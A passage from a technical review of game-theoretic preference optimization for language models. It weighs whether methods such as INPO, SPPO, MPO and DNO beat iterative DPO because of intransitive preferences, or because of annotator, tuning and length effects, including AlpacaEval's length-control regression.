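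When a reward model labeled the preference pairs, INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Preference cycles can't have contributed to that lead, because a reward model's scores put the responses to a prompt in a single order. With the pairwise preference model, the lead was 14.1 points, so INPO had about two thirds of that lead without cycles.

These four runs come close to the four-run test for intransitivity, in which the lead of a game-derived loss should grow when the annotator can represent cyclic preferences. INPO's lead grew by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but shrank by 2.3 on Arena-Hard. If each AlpacaEval score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points and the errors are independent, the 4.8-point change has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Differences between training runs would add to that uncertainty. The pairwise model may also have been more accurate, and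 INPO may benefit more from accurate labels for reasons unrelated to cycles.

INPO's pair selection makes cycles an even less likely explanation. For each prompt, the pairwise model compares eight responses in four pairs. It then compares the winners with one another until one remains, and the losers with one another until only the worst remains. Finally, it compares the overall winner with the overall loser, and Zhang and colleagues keep the pair only if the winner wins again.

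This last check lets INPO discard some prompts on which the annotator's preferences form a cycle. The overall loser lost its first comparison either to the overall winner or to a response that the winner had beaten, directly or through a chain of defeats. If the overall loser now beats the overall winner, the comparisons form a cycle, provided that there were no ties and the annotator's choices don't depend on the order of the responses. Other cycles can still affect which responses reach this check.

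If cycles don't explain INPO's 9.3-point lead with the reward model, other possible explanations include its loss, reference policy and tuning. The fixed reference policy accounts for little of the lead, since INPO without it still scored 7.1 points above iterative DPO. Tuning may matter more. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $1/\eta$, from 0.1 to 0.002, and chose 0.005. These values set the target gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities at 5 to 250, and the chosen value set it at 100. For iterative DPO, they followed an existing implementation and describe no similar search.

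INPO's lead over iterative DPO was also smaller when training started from a stronger model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO reached 41.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and iterative DPO reached 35.4%, a gap of 6.4 points. Zhang's group suggests that the model's earlier preference training left less room for improvement. They don't name the annotator for these runs, so we can't tell from this result how much the gap depends on the kind of annotator.

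On six academic tests, INPO averaged 60.0, SPPO 59.5 and iterative DPO 58.8. INPO's and SPPO's results have been interpreted as evidence for general preferences. But all three methods used the same pairwise model, so the scores compare ways of learning from that model and don't test whether a general preference model is a better annotator.

### MPO and its unmatched baselines

MPO trains the policy against an earlier version of itself and periodically replaces both that opponent and the reference policy with the current policy. Wang and colleagues report that MPO clearly outperformed PPO and iterative DPO on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines real user queries with questions from established tests.

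MPO used the pairwise model as its annotator, while both baselines used the reward model. The two annotators were trained on the same data and had similar RewardBench scores, so a large difference in overall accuracy is unlikely to explain MPO's lead. But because the methods used different annotators, the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the annotator.

Annotators with similar RewardBench scores may still label responses differently during training. The benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while the annotators judged responses from policies that kept changing. If Munos and colleagues are right that pairwise models depend less on the policy that generated their training data, the gap in accuracy could widen as training continues.

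The implementations differed too. Wang's group ran PPO and iterative DPO mostly with the default settings of two separate codebases. They found that iterative DPO performed better when it chose its training pairs from eight responses instead of four, so the baseline's result depended on how many responses it sampled. A fairer test would run iterative DPO with MPO's pairwise model and choose the training pairs through a tournament, as in the INPO experiments.

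Wang and colleagues also compared MPO with a version without self-play, this time using the same pairwise annotator for both. They trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts and scored its responses with a separate cost model, which gives safer responses lower scores. On one set of prompts, the starting model scored 6.37. MPO scored −3.76 after its first round and −11.38 after its third. The version without self-play finished at −4.18, although it was trained on as many prompts as all three MPO rounds combined.

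They conclude that a policy trained with a pairwise annotator can overfit to an opponent that never changes. Another explanation is that the comparisons become too easy to be informative, as may have happened in the fixed-opponent experiment by Munos and colleagues. A developer who replaces a reward model with a pairwise one may therefore also need to update the responses used for comparison, as iterative DPO already does.

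### A stronger annotator that cannot express cycles

The SimPO experiments change the annotator in the opposite direction, from a pairwise model to one that gives each response a single score. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO, first using labels from PairRM and later using labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. The best LC win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, even though ArmoRM cannot express cyclic preferences.

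That 9-point improvement is about twice SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO when both used PairRM. It's also close to INPO's lead over iterative DPO with a reward model. But the improvement depended on the learning rate. At half the best rate, SimPO with ArmoRM only matched its best result with PairRM.

Changing the annotator can therefore move scores as much as changing the objective, but it doesn't explain INPO's lead in the matched comparison. The choice of loss matters even among game-derived methods. With the same pairwise annotator, INPO scored 9.8 points above SPPO, more than twice SPPO's 4.3-point lead over iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored slightly below iterative DPO. If the game formulation were the main cause of these differences, SPPO's scores should have been closer to INPO's than to iterative DPO's.

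Ye and colleagues compared DPO with IPO on the same pairwise labels, using a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They sampled two responses to each prompt, had a Llama-3-8B pairwise model choose the winner, and trained offline on the results. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates were almost identical, at 9.33% for DPO and 9.36% for IPO, but IPO won 59% of comparisons when the judge was the pairwise model that had labeled the data. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption improved results according to that model, but the gain didn't carry over to AlpacaEval's judge.

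Ye's group also tuned IPO more than DPO. They tried three penalty strengths for IPO, which gave AlpacaEval scores from 6.55% to 9.36%, and only one for DPO. The original version of IPO trained poorly, so they averaged its log-probabilities over the length of each response. As a result, the two losses also treated length differently.

The online method reached 17.67%, nearly double the offline results. It ran self-play IPO for three rounds, restarting from the original model each time, and retrained its own preference model on all the labels collected so far. The Llama-3-8B model supplied those labels too, so better labels from a different source can't explain the improvement. But the online method changed several other things at once. It collected new responses, used the best of four samples as one side of each comparison, updated the preference model and trained against a changing opponent.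 Comparing it with online DPO that uses the same retrained preference model would show how much of the improvement requires the game.

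## Whether intransitive preferences are present and exploited

A pairwise annotator can express preference cycles, but a Nash method benefits from this only if the responses it compares contain cycles large enough to matter and those cycles affect training.

### A worked cycle

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model. A wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while B and C win 45% each, so the model scores A highest and gives B and C equal scores. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually beats C only 40% of the time.

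A policy that maximizes this reward always gives A, which loses to C 60% of the time. The Nash policy gives A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. Each response wins exactly half its comparisons with that mixture, so no opponent can beat it.

| Policy | Win rate against always A | Win rate against always B | Win rate against always C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (always A) | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
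| Nash policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a benchmark's fixed opponent always gave B, the reward maximizer would score 80% and the Nash policy 50%. The two policies would tie in a direct match. The Nash policy does better only against an opponent that favours C.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has one fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* also reports Arena-Hard results against a single model, an early version of GPT-4. To test whether the game formulation makes models harder to exploit, a developer would have to freeze each trained model, train a new opponent to beat it, and compare how badly the models lose. Testing each model against many different opponents and reporting its worst result would approximate this with less compute.

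The example also shows how much a cycle can be worth. Let $m_{AB}=P(A\succ B)-\tfrac12$ be the margin by which A beats B, and define $m_{BC}$ and $m_{CA}$ in the same way. For any cycle of three responses, the Nash policy gives each one in proportion to the margin between the other two:

$$\pi^*(A):\pi^*(B):\pi^*(C)=m_{BC}:m_{CA}:m_{AB}.$$

The safest single response is the one that loses by the smallest margin. Mixing therefore improves the worst case by exactly that margin, 10 points here. If 15% of prompts had a cycle like this among their best responses, the average worst-case improvement would be only 1.5 points. When the responses in a cycle are nearly tied, mixing gains almost nothing, even if such cycles are common.

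### Noise, position and pooled raters

Random variation in an annotator's verdicts can look like a cycle in their preferences. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. If the annotator judges each pair once, with these probabilities, the three verdicts form a cycle 22% of the time. Verdicts decided by coin toss would form one 25% of the time. Only repeated comparisons can show whether the underlying probabilities form a cycle.

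Position bias produces false cycles that repeating the comparisons doesn't remove. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders, even when the three responses are identical. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias, but the developer still has to decide how to handle conflicting verdicts.

When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the two responses, treating the pair as a tie discards information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found this with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. In one test, taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. Many apparent ties therefore contained a usable preference,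 and the number of cycles a study counts can depend on how it handles such ties.

Pooling raters' preferences can also create a cycle that no individual rater has. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

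A simple inequality limits the cycles that pooling can create. Any strict ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Averaging over raters who each have a consistent ranking therefore gives

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

The same limit applies if each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with random errors. In the worked cycle the three probabilities add up to 2.1, so pooling alone can't explain the cycle, and at least 10% of the raters must have cyclic preferences of their own. The limit also means that the smallest margin in a pooled cycle is at most one sixth, so a Nash policy can improve the worst case by no more than 17 points, even in the perfectly balanced example with three groups.

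A single rater who weighs several criteria can have much stronger cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three answers that differ in rigor, vividness and richness of detail. A is the most rigorous and the least rich, B is the richest and the least vivid, and C is the most vivid and the least rigorous. Each answer ranks second on the remaining criterion. A rater who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Each answer therefore always loses to one of the others, while an equal mixture of the three wins as often as it loses against any of them.

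Yu and colleagues also suggest that cycles can arise when responses differ by less than the judge can reliably detect. Each verdict may look reasonable by itself even though the verdicts together form a cycle. This near-indifference gives a Nash method little to gain because, unlike a conflict between criteria, it can't produce large margins.

### How many cycles to expect

One theoretical argument for expecting cycles relies on the number of responses. Imagine that an annotator's preference within each pair is equally likely to go either way, independently of every other pair. The chance that $n$ responses contain no cycle at all is

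$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}.$$

If each pairwise preference were an independent fair coin flip, the probability of no cycle among the five responses that SPPO samples per prompt would be about 12%. For the eight that INPO samples, it would be below 0.02%, so nearly every prompt would have a cycle.

That argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. Real responses differ in quality, so an answer that beats one competitor is more likely to beat another. At the opposite extreme, where a single quality score explains every comparison, no cycles occur.

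As an intermediate case, suppose that the annotator has one ranking of the responses but contradicts it on each pair independently with probability $q$. A set of three responses then forms a cycle with probability $q(1-q)$. With $q=5\%$, this probability is 4.75%, so an average of about 2.7 of the 56 sets of three among eight responses would be cycles.

Most of those cycles wouldn't affect the Nash policy. If one response beats every other, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that response, regardless of cycles among the rest. In the example with eight responses and $q=5\%$, one response beats all the others for about 74% of prompts. Cycles can still matter for the remaining quarter, even when their overall rate is low. But this calculation treats every contradiction as a firm preference, whereas an annotator is more likely to contradict its ranking when two responses are close.

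### How often language-model judges are inconsistent

Yu and colleagues credit *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 study by Yi Xu and colleagues, with first identifying the problem in language-model judges. The study used GPT-4 to compare models against different baselines and found that the choice of baseline could change how the models ranked. This is the fixed-opponent problem in practice, since a method's lead on AlpacaEval might shrink or reverse against another opponent.

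Yu's group measured non-transitivity in judgments of seven models' responses to AlpacaEval instructions. The judges compared every pair of responses in both orders, using the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, an average of 68% of responses belonged to a non-transitive group. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average was 82%.

These percentages are the share of responses that belong to a non-transitive group, which is a set of at least three responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each response to every other. A figure of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 68% of comparisons, or of sets of three, were cyclic. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except for one verdict, that the seventh beats the first, the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 sets of three form a cycle. Deciding every comparison by coin toss, without ties, would give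 about 96% on average.

Ties raise the figure further. If A beats B but the judge ties both with C, the three responses count as a non-transitive group because ties connect them. Yu and colleagues treat a verdict that changes with the order of presentation as a tie, so position bias can also raise the figure. When they let the judge declare ties explicitly, Qwen2.5-Max's average rose from 68% to 77%.

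Their main experiment tested whether removing inconsistent judgments from the training data produces a better judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on responses from 14 other models. In one version, they first resolved each non-transitive group into a ranking and discarded the verdicts that contradicted it, about 20% of the data. On test instructions from the same five sources as the training data, the share of responses in non-transitive groups averaged 47% with filtering and 60% without it. Removing a random 20% of the data left the share at 60%.

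Agreement with human annotators rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. It should have fallen if the discarded verdicts had matched human preferences. The test can't rule out cycles in human preferences, because it compares only two responses to each instruction. But it suggests that many of this judge's contradictions were errors, and a method that preserved them would pass those errors on to the policy.

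*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured intransitivity more directly by counting sets of three long answers to the same question for which a judge's verdicts formed a cycle. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each verdict was the majority of three runs at the setting that minimizes randomness, so sampling noise is probably a small part of these rates.

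The rates depend on which sets of three are counted. Jahan and colleagues treat a set as untestable when the first two comparisons have the same winner, since the third can't then complete a cycle. If they left out every set in which the first two verdicts rule out a cycle, deciding each comparison by coin toss would give a rate of 50% instead of 25%. The published rates would then correspond to about 2% to 6% of all sets of three, assuming the comparisons were made in random order.

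Position bias may account for some of these cycles too. Swapping the two answers lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for both Gemini and Llama and raised it by half a point for GPT-4o, the judge with the fewest cycles. This pattern is consistent with a connection between position bias and cycles, but three judges are too few to establish one.

The human preferences in this dataset can't show whether people's judgments contain cycles. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one. Each comment has one score, so these preferences are always transitive, even if the voters' pairwise judgments would have formed a cycle.

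### When a model holds several rankings at once

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) control most carefully for noise and position in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, labelled the options with random letters, and had the models answer each version repeatedly.

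Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, it requires

$$P(A\succ C)\ge\max\{P(A\succ B),\,P(B\succ C)\}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, as do other models that add noise, drawn independently from the same distribution, to each item's fixed score. Chawla and colleagues compared the average shortfall from the condition with what a single ranking plus sampling noise would produce.

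All seven models violated the condition more than noise could explain on all four tasks, even with the wording and order held fixed. Position bias and changes of wording therefore can't explain all the inconsistency. The typical excess over noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

But preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, the condition fails because 75% is less than 80%. A still beats both B and C, so the Nash policy always gives A. The result is therefore strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model as an exact description of these judgments, but much weaker evidence that cycles are common. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete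 over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

They propose that each of a model's answers follows one of several internally consistent rankings, which can differ from answer to answer. Combined, these rankings can produce intransitive preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models and used it to predict held-out pairs. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

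Some of Chawla and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. For Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, they found only one ranking with the mixture model, yet the excess violations were 3.1 and 7.7 points. A single Bradley-Terry ranking can't produce violations beyond noise, so these excess violations must have another cause. They acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture of rankings from correlated noise across comparisons.

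Having several rankings also doesn't guarantee a cycle. On the car dilemmas, the human votes fitted three rankings, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. If each group followed its ranking strictly, the largest group would decide every majority vote, and the pooled preferences would contain no cycles. Cycles could arise only if members of the largest group were unsure about some comparisons.

The factual tasks show that a cycle in an annotator's labels may reflect confusion rather than a preference worth optimizing for. City populations have one correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is actually 19th. Among sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% across the whole task. Training a Nash policy on such labels would fit it to the model's inconsistent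 judgments about Denver.

None of these studies examined the exact setting of Nash training, where an annotator compares several responses sampled from one model. Those responses usually resemble each other more than answers from seven different models do. Near-ties should therefore be more common in training, which may increase the number of cycles but reduce the gain from exploiting each one.

### Which training annotators can express a cycle

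The main experiments with Nash methods differ in whether a cycle could reach the training loss at all.

| Experiment | Annotator | Can its labels for one prompt form a cycle? | How the labels enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Pairwise model | Yes | Each comparison with the opponent's sample |
| Online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues | Pairwise model | Yes | Each comparison of two fresh samples |
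| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | PairRM, a pairwise model | Yes | Best and worst of five by average PairRM score |
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | Pairwise model or reward model | Only with the pairwise model | Winner and loser of a tournament, with a final check |
| MPO | Pairwise model | Yes | Comparisons with an earlier version of the policy |
| DNO, Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, one score per response | No | Pairs with a large score gap |
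| DNO, Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o, one score per response | No | Pairs with a large score gap |
| Diff.-NPO, Hu and colleagues | Average rank across five scorers | No | Best and worst of eight images |
| INPO and DENPO, 2026 comparison | Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model | No | INPO drops pairs with small reward margins; DENPO uses all prompts |

The DENPO experiments show most clearly the mismatch between a paper's motivation and what its experiments test. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* is motivated by non-transitive preferences, and its theory allows any preference function. But its experiments take their labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each response, so the labels contained no cycles for INPO or DENPO to exploit. A response with a higher score does better against every opponent, so updating the opponent can't change which response is best.

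Scoring responses separately rules out preference cycles only if each response has one fixed score. A language model used as a judge can give a probability to every score from 1 to 9. Suppose that response A gets 2, 4 or 9, response B gets 1, 6 or 8, and response C gets 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. If a score is drawn independently for each response and the higher score wins, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, even though all three average 5.

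Wang and colleagues tested this way of comparing score distributions against comparing their averages, which can't produce a cycle. With GPT-4o as the judge and no written reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8% when comparing distributions and 88.0% when comparing averages. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 78.9% and 79.3%. Being able to express cycles didn't improve accuracy, but it had little chance to help because RewardBench tests separate pairs. The reward models in the table output a single number, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

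### Whether training uses the cycle

Suppose a policy starts by giving A, B and C from the worked cycle equally often. Counting each response as tied with itself, A's win rate against the policy is 57%, and B and C have 47% each. The game therefore favours A at first, as the reward model does. A's high win rate depends on beating B, so C overtakes A only once the policy gives B less than one sixth of the time.

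With exact multiplicative-weights updates, that takes ten rounds at a step size of $\eta=1$ and two at $\eta=10$. Most language-model experiments last three rounds, so whether they could benefit from a cycle like this depends on how far each round moves the policy. A method that stops early may never reach the stage where the game and the fixed reward favor different responses. Iterative DPO could also reach that stage, since it resamples too.

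SPPO's way of choosing pairs can hide a cycle within a round. If the sampled responses are A, B and C, A has the best average, and B and C tie for the worst. SPPO may therefore train on A as the winner and C as the loser, even though PairRM prefers C to A in a direct comparison.

Wu and colleagues tested two versions of SPPO. For this pair, the version that averages over all the samples would raise A's probability and lower C's, while the version that uses only the two selected responses would do the reverse, because A wins just 40% of direct comparisons with C. If such reversals were frequent and important, the two versions should have produced noticeably different models, but their final LC win rates were almost identical. Milder cycles, in which the best response by average still beats the worst, could have been present without causing a reversal.

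INPO's final check between the overall winner and the overall loser removes reversals of this kind. Margin-based filters have a similar effect on weaker cycles. If cycles mostly occur among responses of nearly equal quality, keeping only pairs with a clear winner removes many of the comparisons where a general preference function would differ from a single score.

Nash-MD and online IPO train on pairwise preferences without first ranking a group of responses, so cycles in those preferences can affect the policy most directly. Yet in the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, plain self-play only tied with reward maximization. Either the pairwise annotator's preferences contained few important cycles on this task, or training didn't gain anything from them that the judge could detect.

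An experiment with planted cycles would separate these possibilities. A developer could label responses with the two-out-of-three rule for rigor, vividness and richness, so that the cycles are known and strong. The experiment should compare a fixed reward model, iterative DPO and a game-derived loss, using the same labels and number of fresh samples for each. If the game-derived loss beat the fixed reward model, that would show only that it helps to follow the cycle as the policy changes. The loss itself would deserve credit only if it also beat iterative DPO, preferably in a test that pits each final policy against opponents trained to exploit it.

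A test without training would isolate the effect of the game formulation even more cleanly. A model could write several responses to each prompt, and a pairwise annotator could compare all of them in both orders. One selection rule would return the response with the highest average win rate, and the other would draw a response from the Nash mixture. Both rules would use the same responses and labels, with no loss, learning rate or reference policy to tune. In the worked cycle, the first rule would return A, which loses to C 60% of the time, while no response would beat the second rule's mixture more than half the time.

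Wu and colleagues ran only the ranking half of such a test, in which PairRM picked the best of 16 responses. Applying the Nash rule to the same responses would show what the game formulation adds to a good annotator, as long as the evaluation used more than one opponent.

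## Length and judge effects in the reported scores

A model can win more comparisons by writing longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. A preference for length can affect the published scores twice. During training, an annotator that favours long answers marks more of them as winners, so the model learns to write longer ones. During evaluation, a judge with the same preference scores those longer answers higher.

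Dubois and colleagues measured the judge's preference for length by changing only the instructions to the models, asking each to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 64.3% when it was asked for detail and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

It is less clear whether PairRM, SPPO's annotator, prefers longer responses. When Dubois and colleagues applied length control to the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, only three of the top fifteen systems lost points. All three had PairRM in their names and wrote longer responses on average than GPT-4 Turbo. But in the best-of-16 test by Wu and colleagues, the responses PairRM picked from the starting model averaged 1,529 characters, below the model's ordinary average of 1,676.

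The DPO loss can also make responses longer. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response gives the loss more terms that can widen the gap between winner and loser. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Park and colleagues for this effect.

### The length-control regression

The LC win rate comes from a logistic regression. For instruction $x$, let $d_x$ be the length of the evaluated model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. Dubois and colleagues predict the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ as

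$$q_x=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d_x/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function levels off so that very large length differences count little more than large ones. The third term accounts for how difficult each instruction is, $\gamma_x$, and how sensitive each model is to that difficulty, $\psi$.

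To obtain the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

$$\mathrm{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

The length-adjusted score is a prediction of how the judge would compare the responses if the long ones were shorter. Nobody shortens them and runs the judge again, so the score depends on how well the regression separates length from quality.

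The regression sometimes can't separate the model term from the effect of length. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, all instructions are equally difficult, and its responses are always much longer than the baseline's, so that the tanh term is always close to 1. The data then determine only the sum of the model term and $\phi$, which is about 0.41. Setting $\phi$ to 0 or 1 fits the judge's verdicts equally well, but the LC win rate is 60% in the first case and 36% in the second.

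*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes this requirement in terms of causal inference. An accurate estimate needs some long and some short responses from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. Even with a good mix, the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer responses win because they contain more correct information, setting the length term to zero removes that advantage too.

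Length control greatly reduces the effect of verbosity but doesn't eliminate it. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled (LC) win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on the instruction. Asking for more detail changed six models' LC win rates by −0.5 to +5.0 points compared with the ordinary prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose LC win rate varied from 23% to 29% with the length requested. SPPO's 2.1-point lead over Snorkel's iterative DPO model is smaller than several of these changes, none of which required training.

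The main evidence for length control is that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Because those models differ widely in quality, the correlation is weak evidence about whether people would notice a gap of 2 or 3 points between two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

### How much each method lengthened responses

The table gives average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters.

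| Training | Starting model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 2,163 | +29% |
| Iterative DPO by Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 2,189 | +31% |
| Iterative DPO by Snorkel AI | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 2,736 | +63% |
| IPO in rounds | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 2,760 | +65% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 2,066 | +9% |
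| DNO, original experiment | Orca-2.5 | 1,174 | 2,228 | +90% |
| DNO, re-implementation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2,237 | 3,786 | +69% |
| DNO, re-implementation | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,375 | 7,506 | +446% |

The game formulation predicts neither SPPO's modest growth in response length nor DNO's much larger growth. If an annotator prefers the longer response in every pair, always giving the longest response maximizes reward and is also the Nash policy. With or without a game, only the KL penalty or a cap on response length then limits the growth.

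The lengths don't divide by whether a method is derived from the game either. SPPO and IPO can both be derived from it, yet IPO's final responses were about 600 characters longer. The two DPO implementations differed in length by almost as much. Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's shorter responses to more robust regularization from the multiplicative-weights update, but IPO approximates the same update when run in rounds.

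Imitating the teacher doesn't explain why Mistral's responses grew so much longer under DNO. GPT-4o's gold responses averaged between 1,148 and 1,446 characters in each round, far below the trained model's 7,506. Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate conciseness among other qualities, but they added no explicit control for length.

A few very long responses can also raise the average length. For the re-implemented DNO on Llama, the median response was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and about 5% of responses reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. At four characters per token, those responses would account for roughly two thirds of the gap between the mean and the median.

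Length explains little of SPPO's lead over the DPO model trained by the same team. The two models' average response lengths differ by only 26 characters, and SPPO leads by 6.2 points with length control and 7.6 without it. SPPO's comparison with Snorkel's model is less reliable because the average lengths differ by 573 characters.

### When the adjustment favours longer responses

The DNO re-implementation shows how badly length control can work. Tsai and colleagues compared their Llama models with GPT-4-0613, whose responses averaged only 1,140 characters on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. If the judge favours length, models with longer responses should lose more points under length control, but in most of these runs they lost fewer.

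| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average length | LC win rate minus raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2,173 | +12.3 points |
| Starting model | 2,237 | −12.6 points |
| DNO without replay, after fine-tuning | 2,489 | −17.4 points |
| DNO without gold responses | 2,648 | −10.8 points |
| SPIN-style training | 3,207 | −16.5 points |
| DNO, main run | 3,786 | −4.4 points |
| DNO with replay, after fine-tuning | 4,342 | −0.3 points |
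| DNO-Restrictive | 4,802 | −0.4 points |
| Full DNO, ablation run | 5,324 | +5.3 points |

A few runaway responses could produce this pattern by increasing the standard deviation $s$, which shrinks the length term for ordinary responses. An extra 1,500 characters gives a tanh value of 0.91 when $s$ is 1,000 but only 0.29 when $s$ is 5,000. The coefficient $\phi$ could grow to compensate, but Dubois and colleagues regularize it, which discourages large values.

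Runaway responses probably also lose more often, since many are repetitive or cut off. The regression may then estimate that length lowers the chance of winning, in which case removing the length term raises the score. That could also explain why offline DPO gained 12.3 points while the starting model, with almost the same average length, lost 12.6.

Dubois and colleagues had found a related weakness and added the regularization to limit it. They cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left only the best intact. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave an LC win rate of 25.9%. Regularization reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

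The benefit of gold responses in DNO is uncertain because it appears mainly after length control, and Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated that adjustment for responses as long as the full method's. The raw win rates aren't a safe substitute, because the judge may have scored the full method's responses higher for their length. Tsai and colleagues recommend comparing win rates at matched length.

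### Iterative DPO with a length penalty

A developer can also control length during training, without a game. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_t(y_l)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

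Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the winner is longer, the new term already supplies part of the required gap, so the model learns less from the pair. With $\alpha=0.02$, a pair starts the round with a weight of 50% if the two responses are equally long, 12% if the winner is 100 tokens longer, and 88% if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues had proposed a similar loss for offline DPO.

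Liu and colleagues trained OpenChat-3.5, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, for three rounds. The first round used stored responses and no length penalty. In the other two rounds, the current model generated two responses to each prompt, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the winner, so the labels contained no preference cycles.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
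|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on the stored responses | 29.6% | 30.4% | – | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7% | 7.02 |

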